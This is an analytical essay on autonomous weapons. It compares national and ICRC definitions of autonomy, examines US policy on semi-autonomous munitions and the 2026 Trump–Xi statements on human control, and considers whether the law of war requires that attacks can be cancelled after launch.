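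The nuclear statement concerns the decision to use a weapon and does not mention stopping one afterwards. It also leaves out conventional weapons, which are the subject of the Geneva talks.

In September 2026, Donald Trump and Xi agreed to set up a channel for AI safety, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026). The White House said they had also agreed to call the technology "super intelligence". In China's account of the meeting, reported in Stan's *‘Always under human control’* (2026), Xi said the two countries could continue their dialogue and jointly prevent the misuse of AI. In 2022, China also used the phrase in Stan's title to describe acceptable weapons, and its description included the power to suspend them at any time. Nothing indicates that Xi meant the phrase so precisely when discussing AI in general.

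Trump and Xi met again on November 19, 2026, in Shenzhen. The next day, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told CNBC they had agreed that "humans should always be involved in any military decisions that SI makes" (SI is the administration's abbreviation for super intelligence). He added that the technology should not be autonomous "for major military actions", and later said that "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved". AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) quotes parts of the interview.

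Bessent's versions differ in scope. "Any military decisions" could include a munition's choice of one tank over another. "Major" operations probably would not, since destroying a tank does not take a major operation. "Involved" could also describe an officer who orders an attack and then cannot stop it. On that reading, the agreement would add nothing to what the Pentagon's directive already requires. None of the quoted remarks mentions calling off an attack.

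The agreement's status is just as uncertain. The public account of it comes from Bessent's interview, and neither government has explained how it would work (Udinmwen, 2026, *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*). Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026) describes a wider disagreement at the same meeting, where Xi wanted the technology kept under human control and Trump warned that regulation could hamper innovation. The two leaders were due to meet again in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami, where they could explain what the understanding requires. For now, the agreement is best treated as an American official's account of a conversation.

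### Declared policy and fielded weapons

China's 2022 and 2025 papers do not identify any autonomous weapons in Chinese service or explain how their operators would suspend them, so outsiders cannot use the papers to check whether Chinese forces meet China's own test. The Next Web's *China’s new AI policy doesn’t prevent it from building autonomous weapons* (2021) made a similar complaint about an earlier position paper on military AI.

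The war in Ukraine has revealed more about Russian weapons, including the V2U munition, which Ukrainian intelligence says can attack without an operator. If Russia regards the V2U as ordnance, it can field it and still maintain that the V2U is not a lethal autonomous weapon system. Russia also expects to rely more on AI. In TASS's *Russia plans to widely use AI technologies in weapons systems*, the Kremlin says that the state armaments programme for 2027–2036 will use AI widely.

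Mako argues that Russia's conduct in Ukraine undermines its claim that these technologies improve compliance with the law. One of his examples is a small attack drone guided through a fibre-optic cable, which keeps the operator in control even under heavy jamming. Russian forces have used such drones to hunt civilians. Because a person guides the drone and chooses the victim, these attacks are weak evidence about autonomous targeting. They illustrate the limits of an abort command much better, since the operators could have called off the attacks and chose not to.

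## Where semi-autonomous ends and autonomous begins

Governments attach different duties to different categories of weapon, so disputes over how to classify a weapon are often disputes over which duties apply. The United States exempts semi-autonomous munitions from two rounds of senior review. A treaty based on a definition agreed in Geneva would not cover weapons outside that definition, and Russia's exclusion of "ordnance" could leave out many of them. Officials and scholars disagree about where US policy draws the line between semi-autonomous and autonomous weapons, and the Red Cross, Britain, France and China each draw it differently.

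### The Harpy under eight definitions

The Harpy is a good test case because nobody disputes what it does. Allen (2022) writes in CSIS's *DOD Is Updating Its Decade-Old Autonomous Weapons Policy, but Confusion Remains Widespread* that its manufacturer openly acknowledges it is an autonomous weapon. In its autonomous mode, it attacks any source whose emissions match a stored library of enemy radars. Allen says it can loiter for up to nine hours, while Brookings gives two and a half, perhaps because they describe different versions.

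The American definition depends on who selected the target. Nobody chose the particular radar that the Harpy strikes, so the Harpy is autonomous. It is also autonomous under the Red Cross's 2016 definition, which depends on what the weapon can do rather than on an operator's choice. That definition covers any weapon that can select ("search for or detect, identify, track, select") and attack targets without human intervention. *A Comparative Analysis of the Definitions of Autonomous Weapons Systems* (Taddeo and Blanchard, 2022) compares 12 official definitions from 2012 to 2020, including the Red Cross's.

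The CBU-105, the bomb that scatters 40 submunitions over a group of armoured vehicles, is semi-autonomous under the American definition but autonomous under the Red Cross's. Work explains that the Pentagon classifies it this way because a person chose the group. But each submunition finds and strikes its own vehicle without human intervention, which fits the Red Cross's wording. The Red Cross would not consider the bomb illegal for that reason alone. The ICRC's *Autonomous Weapon Systems and IHL* (2025) proposes prohibiting only unacceptable autonomous weapons and restricting the others.

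Britain long set a much higher threshold. In 2018 its Ministry of Defence defined an autonomous system as one "capable of understanding higher-level intent and direction". A House of Lords committee found this out of step with Britain's partners, whose definitions depended on whether a human intervened. Taddeo and Blanchard objected in 2022 that no AI system had such abilities. Today's language models interpret instructions far better, but the Harpy would not meet the 2018 definition because it only compares radar signals with a list. Under Britain's newer test of context-appropriate human involvement, whether the Harpy counts as autonomous depends on whether limits set before launch are enough involvement.

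France told the Geneva talks in 2016 that lethal autonomous weapons "do not currently exist" and would have "absolutely no link" with the chain of command. The Harpy had been in service for two decades by then, so France cannot have meant weapons like it. The French ethics committee's 2021 definition also excludes the Harpy, because it does not change its own orders.

In 2017 the Netherlands defined an autonomous weapon as one that selects and engages targets matching preset criteria, after people have deployed it knowing that the attack "cannot be stopped by human intervention". The Harpy meets this definition. With a working abort link it would no longer do so, but it would still be autonomous under the American definition, as an operator-supervised weapon.

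China's proposed ban would not cover the Harpy, which attacks only radars and does not learn. The ban would cover only weapons that operate without human intervention during the whole "task", which Wyatt points out is also unclear, since a task could be one decision to use force, the search for a target or an entire mission. Yet a 2011 definition from the People's Liberation Army covered weapons that use AI to "automatically pursue, distinguish, and destroy enemy targets". The Harpy could meet that definition if matching signals against a library counts as AI.

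| Definition | What makes a weapon autonomous | The Harpy |
|---|---|---|
| United States, 2023 | It can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator | Autonomous |
| ICRC, 2016 | It can select and attack targets without human intervention | Autonomous |
| Netherlands, 2017 | It picks targets by preset criteria, and nobody can stop the attack | Autonomous |
| Britain, 2018 | It understands higher-level intent | Not autonomous |
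| Britain, 2022 | It is "fully autonomous" if it lacks context-appropriate human involvement | Not fully autonomous, if preset limits are enough |
| France, 2016 | It has no link at all with the chain of command, and belongs to the future | Not autonomous |
| France, 2021 | It is "fully autonomous" if it can change its own rules or exceed its orders | Partially autonomous at most |
| China, 2022 | It is "unacceptable" if it has all five features | Outside the ban |

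A state that sets a high threshold for autonomy can renounce autonomous weapons while giving up little. Britain used to state that it had no plans to develop or acquire them. The advocacy group Article 36, quoted by Taddeo and Blanchard, replied that this "could appear progressive without actually applying any constraint" on the weapons Britain might build.

### Too broad or too narrow?

Wood (2025), in *Bombs, Bots, and the Principle of Distinction*, warns that the American and Red Cross definitions cover far more than futuristic machines, including "mundane platforms that have existed for decade[s]". Anyone who adopts one of these definitions and then argues against autonomous weapons in general is also arguing against ship defence guns. This is a fair warning to campaigners but a weak objection to the definitions, because a government can define a category broadly and still set different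 duties for different weapons within it, as the Pentagon does when it exempts those guns from senior review.

Gubrud (2015) makes nearly the opposite complaint in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, arguing that the semi-autonomous label covers weapons that in effect choose their own targets. Such a weapon may seek, detect, identify, rank and attack targets as long as an operator did the "selecting", which may happen before the weapon starts to look.

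His main example is the American Long-Range Anti-Ship Missile. Its manufacturer's promotional video showed the missile, out of contact with any person, flying around unexpected threats, searching for an enemy fleet, identifying one ship to attack and planning its approach. The Pentagon confirmed to a *New York Times* reporter that it classed the missile as semi-autonomous.

Saxon (2016) discusses the same missile in *A human touch*, a study of how the Pentagon developed its standard of "appropriate levels of human judgment". He explains that the drafters defined autonomous weapons as those that "select and engage" targets because they wanted to concentrate on lethality, where human judgment and the law of armed conflict both apply. One drawback of this definition is that a missile can gain range, search time and sophistication without changing category. Saxon concludes that the line is becoming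 "a distinction without a difference", a phrase that Gubrud credits to Heather Roff. He also predicts that faster machines and the pursuit of military advantage will eventually make the judgment standard ineffective.

The 2023 directive addresses part of this criticism by defining a "specific target group", which excludes a general class or model of target. Scharre (2023), in *DoD Autonomous Weapons Policy*, calls this the directive's most significant clarification because it directly affects what counts as an autonomous weapon. If operators have located a particular flotilla and send the anti-ship missile at it, the missile is semi-autonomous even though it picks the ship. If they send it to look for any ship of a certain class, it is autonomous. The two missions really are different, although the missile may be identical. Gubrud wanted a treaty to forbid autonomous systems from seeking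 "generic target classes". The Pentagon now allows such weapons but generally requires senior review.

Gubrud's point about recognition still applies under the new definition. An officer can choose a particular cruiser, but the missile receives only radar and infrared signals, which weather or the enemy may have degraded. Its computer scores how well those signals match the cruiser, and the missile attacks if the score exceeds a set threshold. Engineers cannot require certainty, because the missile would then never attack, so software decides whether the object it detects is the ship the officer chose.

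Scharre and Horowitz, replying to Gubrud, preferred to reserve the word "decision" for people and to call a weapon semi-autonomous if a human has decided which targets it should engage. This definition is sensible for assigning responsibility, because it identifies the person who chose the target, but it is less helpful for judging danger. If an officer fires a missile at an enemy cruiser, and the missile searches a wide area and cannot tell the cruiser from a nearby cruise liner, the liner's passengers are at risk no matter who chose the target.

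The Pentagon has also changed its definition of target selection, which is relevant to this argument. The 2012 text, as Gubrud quotes it, defined selection as "the determination" that a target "is to be engaged", while the 2023 text defines it as "the identification" of a target "for engagement". A determination sounds like a decision, whereas software routinely performs identification. Semi-autonomous weapons may identify "potential" targets, so identifying a target "for engagement" must mean something more, but the directive does not explain how to tell the two apart.

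Gubrud proposes "autonomy without mystery", which counts a system as autonomous if it operates without further human intervention, whatever anyone intended. This definition would cover homing missiles. A treaty could then list the kinds of autonomous weapon it allows, such as defences against incoming munitions, and attach conditions to them. Scharre and Horowitz objected that a German torpedo of the Second World War already homed in on propeller noise, so this definition would make the whole debate "a lot of fuss for nothing". Gubrud answered that the debate is about future weapons.

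His rule is easier to apply than the Pentagon's because nobody has to establish what a commander intended. But it is still hard to decide which weapons to exempt. Negotiators who wanted to keep the AIM-120 missile and ban the anti-ship missile would have to explain how the two differ, and would probably have to discuss who chose the target.

Taddeo and Blanchard define autonomy separately from control. On their definition, an autonomous weapon can at least change its own internal states to reach a goal without another agent's direct intervention, and can "identify, select or attack" a target by itself. It may still operate with a human in, on or out of the loop, so it need not be uncontrolled, as is commonly assumed. However, the word "or" makes the category very wide, since a missile that only attacks an aircraft chosen by a person would seem to qualify. The definition is useful for describing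 weapons, but it cannot show which of them need extra safeguards, a question Taddeo and Blanchard leave to later ethical and legal work.

### The formation that scatters

In a July 2026 Just Security article, Tan describes a case that the Pentagon's definition leaves open. Aerial reconnaissance spots a formation of enemy tanks, and twenty minutes later a brigade launches a swarm of drones against it. By the time the swarm arrives, the tanks have broken formation and gone looking for cover. At launch, the tanks were a specific target group, because the directive lists a tank formation as an example of one. It is unclear whether the swarm would still count as semi-autonomous if it now hunted the tanks individually.

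The swarm could reasonably still count as semi-autonomous if the tanks separate. An operator selected those tanks, and they are the same tanks wherever they drive. The directive requires a "discrete" group but does not require its members to stay together. It also lets semi-autonomous weapons acquire, track and identify potential targets. The swarm could also stay inside the area its commander assigned.

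Once the chosen tanks separate, the swarm may be unable to distinguish them from other tanks of the same model. If it attacks any tank that matches, it is searching an area for a type of tank, which the directive excludes from the definition of a specific target group. Tan thinks this search would arguably break the chain of human judgment that began with the original selection.

The directive's clause on homing missiles depends on how likely the seeker is to find only the selected targets. The swarm could be classified in the same way, by how likely it is that a matching tank belonged to the formation.

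Suppose the formation had ten tanks that could drive at 30 kilometres an hour in any direction, and the surrounding country held one unrelated tank of the same model for every 20 square kilometres. Five minutes after scattering, the ten could be anywhere within a radius of 2.5 kilometres, an area of about 20 square kilometres. The swarm would find about one unrelated tank among eleven, so roughly nine in ten matches would be correct. After twenty minutes, the radius would be 10 kilometres and the area about 314 square kilometres. The swarm would find around 16 unrelated tanks, and fewer than four in ten matches would be correct. These numbers are invented, but the search area does grow with the square of the delay, so waiting twice as long brings in about four times as many unrelated tanks.

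A tank other than the intended target might well belong to the enemy, in which case the brigade could lawfully attack it. It might also be friendly, or be parked beside a house that nobody considered when approving the strike.

Work describes older American weapons on either side of the swarm. The CBU-105 covers a patch of about 1,500 by 500 feet, directly over vehicles that a person chose. The Tomahawk Anti-Ship Missile of the early 1980s was fired at an enemy ship's estimated position. If it found nothing there, it searched the whole area that the ship could have reached at top speed since launch. Work classes this missile as autonomous, even though its users had a ship in mind. The Low-Cost Autonomous Attack System, a small munition built to find missile launchers, could search 62 square miles. The Pentagon never fielded it because leaders thought the risk of unintended engagements was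 too high, especially in longer or wider searches. In the example above, the tanks could scatter over an area that large in about 15 minutes.

Tan's swarm therefore sets out like the CBU-105 and ends up like the Tomahawk. Work's categories are not an official ruling, and they predate the 2023 definition, but they point to the same answer as the clause on homing missiles. The swarm's category depends on what still connects it to the tanks that a person chose:

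- If a surveillance drone has followed each tank since the selection and passes on its position, the swarm is semi-autonomous, because it is attacking the chosen tanks.
- If the commander has good grounds to believe that no other tanks are in the area, it is probably semi-autonomous, on the same reasoning as a homing missile.
- If the swarm sends back images and an operator picks each tank again, it is semi-autonomous because there has been a new selection.
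- If it attacks any tank of that model within the area, it is autonomous.

The service that buys the swarm must choose among these options before a formation scatters. If the designers intend the software to keep searching for matching tanks after the formation breaks up, the swarm has an autonomous mode from the start and needs both approvals. If they program it to break off or ask the operator, it has no autonomous mode and does not need both approvals.

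Tan reports that in Operation Spiderweb, Ukraine's June 2025 attack on Russian airfields, operators selected the final target groups on their screens. The drones could then adjust their paths and rank targets themselves, even if the radio link failed. Parked aircraft are unlikely to disperse in the last minutes of an attack, so the operators' selection stayed accurate for longer than it would have for mobile targets.

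### What a weapon can do and what its users allow

A flaw in the American definitions makes some weapons hard to classify even when their targets are stationary. The definitions describe an autonomous weapon as one that "can" select and engage targets without further intervention, and a semi-autonomous weapon as one that "is intended to" engage only targets an operator has selected. Because the first definition refers to ability and the second to intention, a single weapon can meet both.

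In the Lieber Institute's *Why Binding Limitations on Autonomous Weapons Will Remain Elusive*, retired US Army lawyer Brian Cox writes that the C-RAM, which shoots down incoming rockets, artillery shells and mortar rounds, could be semi-autonomous, supervised or autonomous depending on how its crew uses it. He would instead classify weapons by a combination of their purpose, how much autonomy they can reach in each mode, what that autonomy contributes and how engineers programmed it. This would describe the C-RAM more accurately, but a government would still have to decide which combinations call for review.

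Cox also argues that humans make the C-RAM's targeting decisions, because software engineers decided in advance what counts as a threat. By that reasoning, no programmed weapon would be autonomous. The Pentagon's definitions avoid this result by requiring that an operator select the target, so an engineer's earlier choices do not count.

Anduril's Altius drones show that an attacking weapon can be able to do more than it is permitted to do. According to Tan, they can even coordinate with one another in hunter-killer swarms. The Altius looks autonomous in ability, but it is semi-autonomous in use because an operator reportedly approves each attack. Tan handles this by treating a weapon as fully autonomous only if it is both able and authorised to select and engage targets alone. The directive's definition does not mention authorisation, but Tan's reading fits another of the directive's rules,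 which requires commanders to use each weapon consistently with its approval as autonomous or semi-autonomous.

Whether a software setting can change a weapon's category depends on who controls the setting. If the operator can switch between approving each attack and letting the drone proceed alone, the weapon has an autonomous mode. Scharre reads the 2023 text as requiring review for any weapon with such a mode. That is slightly too strong, because supervised defensive guns remain exempt, but it holds for an attack drone. The drone needs review whichever mode it is in, even if no operator ever uses the autonomous one.

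The semi-autonomous label is much easier to defend if the manufacturer has left that mode out of the version the military buys. A later update that added the mode would make the weapon autonomous, and the Department of Defense requires approval for modifications of this kind.

The hardest case is a drone whose software would let it attack without human approval but whose written procedures forbid this. The test in the directive's main text is whether the weapon has any mode in which it is "intended to function" autonomously, while the test in the flow chart is whether it is "only intended to be used" as a semi-autonomous weapon. A programme office could more easily meet the flow chart's test by pointing to the procedures. The main text should probably prevail, since the flow chart is only meant to "help determine" which weapons need review, but the two ought to match. A procedure is the weakest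 of these restraints. Gubrud calls weapons that need only a human "Go" nearly autonomous, because engineers could readily modify them to work without it. He suggests keeping an encrypted record of each human decision and the data behind it, so that others could check that a person had made the decision.

AeroVironment's earlier Switchblade 600 munitions, which guided themselves only in the final dive, are simpler to classify. Because a person selected their targets, they are semi-autonomous under the US definition and probably not autonomous weapons under the Red Cross's. Gubrud would call them operationally autonomous once they needed no further help. The US category stays the same even if the link fails during the dive and nobody can call off the strike. It also stays the same for the newer version, which the company advertises as able to classify vehicles and people, as long as an operator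 still picks the target.

The case of the Turkish Kargu-2 is less clear because the facts are disputed. In 2021 a report to the UN Security Council described its use by Libyan government forces in the country's civil war. According to Tan's paraphrase, the forces used the drone to identify and engage supply convoys and retreating fighters "without data connectivity between the operator and the munition". Some analysts concluded that it had acted fully autonomously. Its manufacturer, STM, disputes this and says that a human operator carries out its precision strikes from start to finish.

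Neither account establishes whether the Kargu-2 attacks in Libya were autonomous. A munition that attacks without a data link would be autonomous if it chose the target itself, but semi-autonomous if an operator chose the target before the link ended, as with a Switchblade in its final dive. Classifying the attacks therefore requires knowing what the operators had selected before contact ended, which the UN report, as Tan relays it, does not establish. STM's statement describes how the company means people to use the drone, which does not rule out an autonomous mode or a different practice in Libya. The Kargu-2 is therefore poor evidence that an autonomous weapon has already hunted people, although one may have.

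### What would settle the dispute

Even Pentagon officers have misread the categories. Allen quotes Colonel Marc Pelini, then a division chief in the military's joint counter-drone office, as saying in February 2021 that existing policy required "a human within the decision cycle" to authorise an engagement. Two months later General Mike Murray, the head of Army Futures Command, described a similar rule for lethal attacks on people, but neither rule existed. Pelini's mistake is more striking because supervised systems that defend bases against drones are among those the policy exempts from senior review.

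Gubrud feared that officials would stretch the semi-autonomous label to avoid scrutiny. These officers made the opposite mistake and thought the policy stricter than it was. If the line is unclear, officials may give up a permitted defence or approve a weapon without the review it needed.

Allen also reported in 2022 that no organisation in the Pentagon had tried to get a weapon through senior review, and he took this as proof of how demanding the process was. It could equally mean that the services had found ways to call their weapons semi-autonomous. Outsiders could not check. When groups affiliated with the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots asked how the Pentagon had used the process, it told them in January 2023 that it could not comment on specific weapons, according to Breaking Defense (2023). Tan infers from the directive that the United States does not currently authorise any offensive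 fully autonomous weapon. This inference goes further than the text, which allows such weapons once the senior officials approve them.

Publishing the classifications of real weapons would help most with this problem. Human Rights Watch's *Review of the 2023 US Policy on Autonomy in Weapons Systems* (2023) calls for transparent reviews, and Allen proposed a handbook with a diagram showing which weapons need review. The 2023 flow chart partly met Allen's request, but its users must decide whether a weapon is semi-autonomous, and it does not show how to do so in doubtful cases. A list of about a dozen weapons, with reasons for each classification, could show this. For instance, it might state that the anti-ship missile is semi-autonomous only when operators send it at ships they have already located, and specify whether the Altius has a mode that triggers review.

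The Pentagon could reasonably object that an enemy would learn from such reasons how a weapon searches and how to fool it. But it could begin with weapons it has retired or cancelled, such as the Tomahawk Anti-Ship Missile and the Low-Cost Autonomous Attack System, whose search methods Work has already described publicly.

Tan would prefer a tighter definition of a specific target group. The Pentagon could specify that a group remains specific only while the weapon or its operators can tell its members from other objects of the same type. That would settle the case of the scattered tanks. The Pentagon could also set a maximum time since someone last observed the group. This would be easier to check but cruder, because a twenty-minute gap matters more for moving tanks than for ships in harbour. The Geneva talks have the same gap in their definition. The chair's statement of September 2026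 also gave a particular formation as an example of a specific group but did not address what happens when the formation breaks up.

Even a tight definition would not settle who really makes the selection. Tan describes plans for "agentic warfare", in which AI systems combine incoming data and propose courses of action to commanders. If software finds the tank formation, recommends the strike and ranks the targets, and an officer agrees after a glance, the officer has selected the group. The weapon is therefore semi-autonomous, however little thought the officer gave the choice.

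The Pentagon could make either change by itself, but neither would persuade other governments to draw the line where the United States does. Wyatt notes that definitions with similar general wording often diverge when applied, and that states have political and strategic reasons to keep their own. Published classifications would also help here, because governments that cannot agree on what "autonomous" means could still each state whether their rules cover the Harpy and whether they would require that someone be able to call off its attack.

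## Whether the law of war already requires that an attack can be stopped

The law of war applies to the Harpy however governments classify it. That law requires attackers to call off an attack when they learn that it would strike civilians unlawfully. If this also means that someone must always be able to call off an attack, weapons that nobody can stop are already illegal, and a new treaty would only confirm that.

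The duty to cancel an attack probably does not require that every attack can be stopped. Armies have long fired shells that nobody could recall, and older treaties accept some weapons that deactivate themselves. But combined with the rule on the choice of weapons, the duty can oblige a commander who has a recallable munition to use it.

### The duty to cancel

Article 57 of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 addition to the Geneva Conventions, lists the precautions attackers must take to spare civilians. Those who plan or decide on an attack must do everything feasible to verify that the target is military. They must choose weapons and tactics that limit civilian harm, and may not launch an attack if they expect that harm to be excessive relative to the military advantage. Paragraph 2(b) adds that an attack "shall be cancelled or suspended if it becomes apparent" that the target is not military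 or has special protection, or that the civilian harm would be excessive.

Paragraph 2(b) does not specify who must cancel an attack. Quéguiner (2006), in *Precautions under the law governing the conduct of hostilities*, and the ICRC's 1987 commentary on the protocol both interpret it as a duty on everyone involved, above all the people who carry out the attack. Crews may see something that the planners did not know about. In an example from a 1994 Australian military manual, aircrew find a protective emblem, such as a red cross, on a building they have orders to destroy as a command centre. They must hold off and ask for confirmation.

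Quéguiner, an ICRC lawyer writing in a personal capacity, describes two cases from NATO's air war against Yugoslavia in 1999. On April 14, after several attacks on a convoy, planners began to doubt that it was military. They suspended the operation for more than 20 minutes, sent a slower aircraft to look, and called off the attacks when they heard that the convoy included civilian vehicles. NATO described the other case at a briefing on April 18. A pilot had already launched a guided weapon at a radar when he or she noticed a church nearby. The pilot steered the weapon away, and it exploded in the woods.

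The church case is good evidence that the duty can continue after launch, but it does not show that every weapon must be steerable, because the weapon in that case already was. The duty also arises only when a problem becomes "apparent", so it does not apply if nobody learns of the problem.

### Who is bound, and to what

More than 170 states have joined Additional Protocol I, including Britain, France, Australia, China and Russia. The United States, Israel and Turkey have not, but they are still bound by customary law, the rules that arise when states generally follow a practice because they believe the law requires it. Jensen (2020), in *Autonomy and Precautions in the Law of Armed Conflict*, writes that Article 57(2) codifies customary rules that bind all states. Jensen is a law professor and former US Army lawyer who opposes any general requirement for human judgment in targeting, so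 he has no obvious motive to overstate the duty.

The ICRC's version of the customary rule requires attackers to do "everything feasible" to cancel or suspend the attack. Paragraph 2(b) of the treaty omits those words, although the treaty's duty to verify targets includes them. On paper, Russia has therefore accepted a stricter duty than custom imposes on the United States. Britain has not, because when it ratified the protocol in 1998 it declared that paragraph 2(b) binds only people with the authority and the practical possibility to cancel or suspend the attack. The difference between treaty and custom probably matters little, because Quéguiner generally treats the article's precautions as limited to what is feasible. *Protocol II as Amended on 3 May 1996* (1996), the CCW's protocol on mines, defines feasible precautions as "practicable or practically possible" given the circumstances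 at the time, including humanitarian and military considerations.

The United States accepts that it must take feasible precautions. In a 2019 speech quoted by Jensen, Paul Ney, then the Pentagon's general counsel, said that law-of-war treaties seek to ensure such precautions are taken, but that human control "is not, and should not be, an end in itself". Pentagon doctrine, quoted in Cox's article for the Lieber Institute, also requires personnel to refrain from attacks they expect to cause excessive civilian harm. Neither statement mentions stopping a weapon after launch.

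### The argument that someone must be able to cancel

The strict reading starts from Article 57's separate duty to cancel an attack, which would have no purpose if careful planning were always enough. The ICRC's *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (2026) concludes that instructions issued before an attack cannot be sufficient precautions by themselves.

The ICRC holds that an attack begins when a person activates the weapon, because from then on the weapon can strike without further human action. On this view, a munition's whole search is part of the attack, and the duty to cancel applies throughout. The mine protocol gives this view some support, because it applies its rule against indiscriminate use to the placement of a mine, which may happen months before the mine explodes. But the ICRC acknowledges that opinions differ, and an attack could instead begin only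 when the weapon selects a particular target.

Even if it did, the first paragraph of Article 57 would still apply during the search, because it requires "constant care" to spare civilians in all military operations, including troop movements before any attack. The *Tallinn Manual 2.0*, a study of the law of cyber warfare that Jensen helped to write, interprets this as requiring awareness of the situation throughout an operation, not only during preparation. This interpretation helps answer the dispute over timing, but "constant care" is too general to establish that a munition needs an abort link.

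According to the ICRC, choosing an autonomous weapon cannot justify omitting a precaution that would have been feasible with a different weapon. A commander who could have used a recallable munition therefore cannot defend a strike by saying that the one launched had no radio. The ICRC concludes that weapons must be designed so that users can monitor them, intervene and deactivate them in time.

In its strictest form, the argument implies that using a weapon that nobody can stop breaches the duty, but the ICRC would allow such a weapon if it could destroy or neutralize itself. The ICRC would also require a back-up feature that deactivates the weapon once it no longer serves its military purpose. This wording comes almost directly from the mine protocol's clause on remotely delivered mines other than anti-personnel mines, but the ICRC omits that clause's qualification, "to the extent feasible".

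### The argument that care before launch is enough

Jensen notes that some attacks, such as those with missiles or field guns, cannot be cancelled once under way. Horowitz and Scharre, whom he quotes, trace the problem back to the first thrown rock. The states that negotiated Article 57 had large stocks of artillery and unguided rockets, and they are very unlikely to have meant to ban these weapons through a clause about cancelling attacks. On this reading, the duty to cancel lasts until launch. After that, cancelling is no longer feasible, and civilians depend on the precautions the attackers took beforehand. Britain's 1998 declaration supports this reading because it limits the duty to those with a practical possibility of cancelling, which nobody has once a shell is in flight.

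Cox's account of proportionality fits this reading. Proportionality depends on the harm and advantage the attackers expected, given the information reasonably available to them, and not on the outcome. Destroying a bus whose arrival nobody could have foreseen does not by itself make the attack unlawful.

The comparison with artillery weakens as the flight gets longer and the attackers' information goes out of date. *Target Selection by Autonomous Weapon Systems* (Sari, 2026) argues that a munition that searches for an hour also differs from artillery because the duty to verify a target concerns the actual object the weapon will strike. If a commander has chosen only a category, such as a model of tank, nobody has yet identified that object, so the commander cannot complete the duty at activation.

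Sari disagrees with the ICRC's expectation that users assess every possible strike before they activate the weapon. His argument is about verifying targets, not cancelling attacks, but it would be strange to require checks to continue after launch if their results could not affect the attack.

Jensen also asks more of autonomous weapons than his remarks about missiles suggest. He writes that all of them must be able to cancel or suspend an attack, using evidence from outside or evidence they have gathered themselves. The two positions are compatible if the weapon itself can cancel the attack. A munition that recognised a bus and broke off its attack would meet Jensen's requirement without a radio link.

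The ICRC would not accept such software as enough on its own, because it insists that people must make the legal judgments. Both sides want some way to stop an autonomous weapon's attack, and much of their disagreement is about whether a person has to stop it.

### One hour, one valley and a bus

Suppose a commander launches a munition that spends an hour searching a valley for one model of tank. After twenty minutes, a bus full of civilians stops beside a tank of that model. The tank is still a lawful target, so the attack becomes unlawful only if the expected harm to the passengers is excessive compared with the advantage of destroying the tank. If the strike is part of a coordinated attack, that advantage could include the tank's role in the larger operation. Assume the harm would still be excessive.

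| What happens | If someone must be able to cancel | If the duty binds only where cancelling is feasible |
|---|---|---|
| The operator sees the bus and has a working abort link | The operator must abort | The operator must abort |
| A surveillance drone shows the commander the bus, but the munition has no link | Breach, because nobody can stop the munition | No breach of the duty to cancel |
| Nobody sees the bus, and the munition has no link | Breach on the strictest version | No breach of the duty to cancel |
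| The commander knew before launch that buses stop there every half hour | The launch was unlawful | The launch was unlawful |
| The munition detects the bus and breaks off by itself | Not enough by itself, in the ICRC's view | Enough, in Jensen's view |

The two readings lead to the same result if the operator can abort the attack or if the commander could have foreseen the bus. The ICRC requires users to account for all reasonably foreseeable changes between activation and strike, across the whole search area and throughout the search. Cox's test also counts harm that the commander expected, so regular bus traffic would make the launch unlawful under either reading.

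The hardest case is the commander who watches the bus arrive and cannot stop the attack. Here the rule on choosing weapons may matter more than the rule on cancelling attacks. If the commander also had a version of the munition with an abort link, and the radio would have worked in that valley, launching the version without a link would be hard to defend. The ICRC argues that the law may sometimes require choosing a weapon that allows rapid intervention over one that does not.

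Quéguiner makes a similar argument about precision. States have no duty to buy the most precise weapons available, but they must use the ones they have when practically possible. Many lawyers disagree, and the 1994 Australian manual left the choice between guided and unguided bombs to the commander. Feasibility also limits the duty. If the enemy was jamming the radio, or if transmitting would have revealed the launch crew's position, the recallable version might not have been practical. In that case, the commander could have cut the search from an hour to ten minutes, ending it before the bus arrived.

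This middle position fits the law better than either extreme. It keeps artillery legal while giving the duty to cancel some effect on weapons that stay in the air for a long time. But it leaves a gap, because an army can avoid having to choose recallable munitions by not buying any. The ICRC's design requirement would close this gap and is sensible, but it is difficult to find in the text of Article 57, which regulates how people conduct attacks and does not mention how engineers build weapons.

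### Mines and torpedoes that must disarm themselves

Older treaties deal with weapons that nobody can call back once deployed. Hague Convention VIII of 1907, in the text published by the U.S. State Department, forbids drifting contact mines unless they become harmless within an hour after the person who laid them "ceases to control them". Anchored mines must become harmless as soon as they break loose, and torpedoes when they miss. The parties undertake to do their utmost to make anchored mines harmless within a limited time, and to announce the danger zones if the mines are no longer being watched.

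The convention's legal force is weak. It applies only if every state fighting in the war is a party, and *1907 Hague Convention VIII*, an article on the treaty, finds that it has never strictly applied in any war. It also covers only mines that explode on contact, not modern ones that sense a passing ship. The article nevertheless concludes that the convention has influenced customary law on sea mines. The United States ratified it in 1909, according to an American edition of the treaty, *Convention Relative to the Laying of Automatic Submarine Contact Mines* (1907).

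The CCW's mine protocol sets standards for anti-personnel mines that aircraft, artillery or rockets scatter from a distance. No more than 10 percent of activated mines may fail to destroy themselves within 30 days. Each mine must also have a back-up feature that deactivates it, so that no more than one in 1,000 still works as a mine after 120 days. If an army scattered 10,000 of these mines, up to 1,000 could remain undestroyed after 30 days, but no more than ten could still work after 120 days.

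These figures do not apply to all mines. *Protocol II as Amended on 3 May 1996* requires remotely delivered anti-vehicle mines to have similar mechanisms only "to the extent feasible", and gives no percentages for them. Anti-personnel mines laid by hand are exempt from the figures if they are in a marked area, soldiers monitor it, and a fence or other barrier keeps civilians out. For those mines, the protocol allows human monitoring instead of self-termination.

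The 2008 treaty on cluster munitions follows a similar approach. As the ICRC explains, a weapon is exempt from the ban only if it carries at most nine explosive submunitions, each of which seeks out only one object and has electronic features for self-destruction and self-deactivation. The CBU-105 carries 40 submunitions, so it is not exempt.

The analogy with autonomous weapons is strong in one respect, which is that a sensor sets off a mine after the person who laid it has gone. For this reason, the ICRC regards mines as rudimentary autonomous weapons. In these treaties, governments accepted that nobody could recall certain weapons, as long as there were limits on how long or where they stayed dangerous. This counts against the strict reading of Article 57. It also counts against the claim that existing law is enough, because states negotiated the self-destruction figures almost twenty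 years after Article 57 and evidently thought its general rules needed detail.

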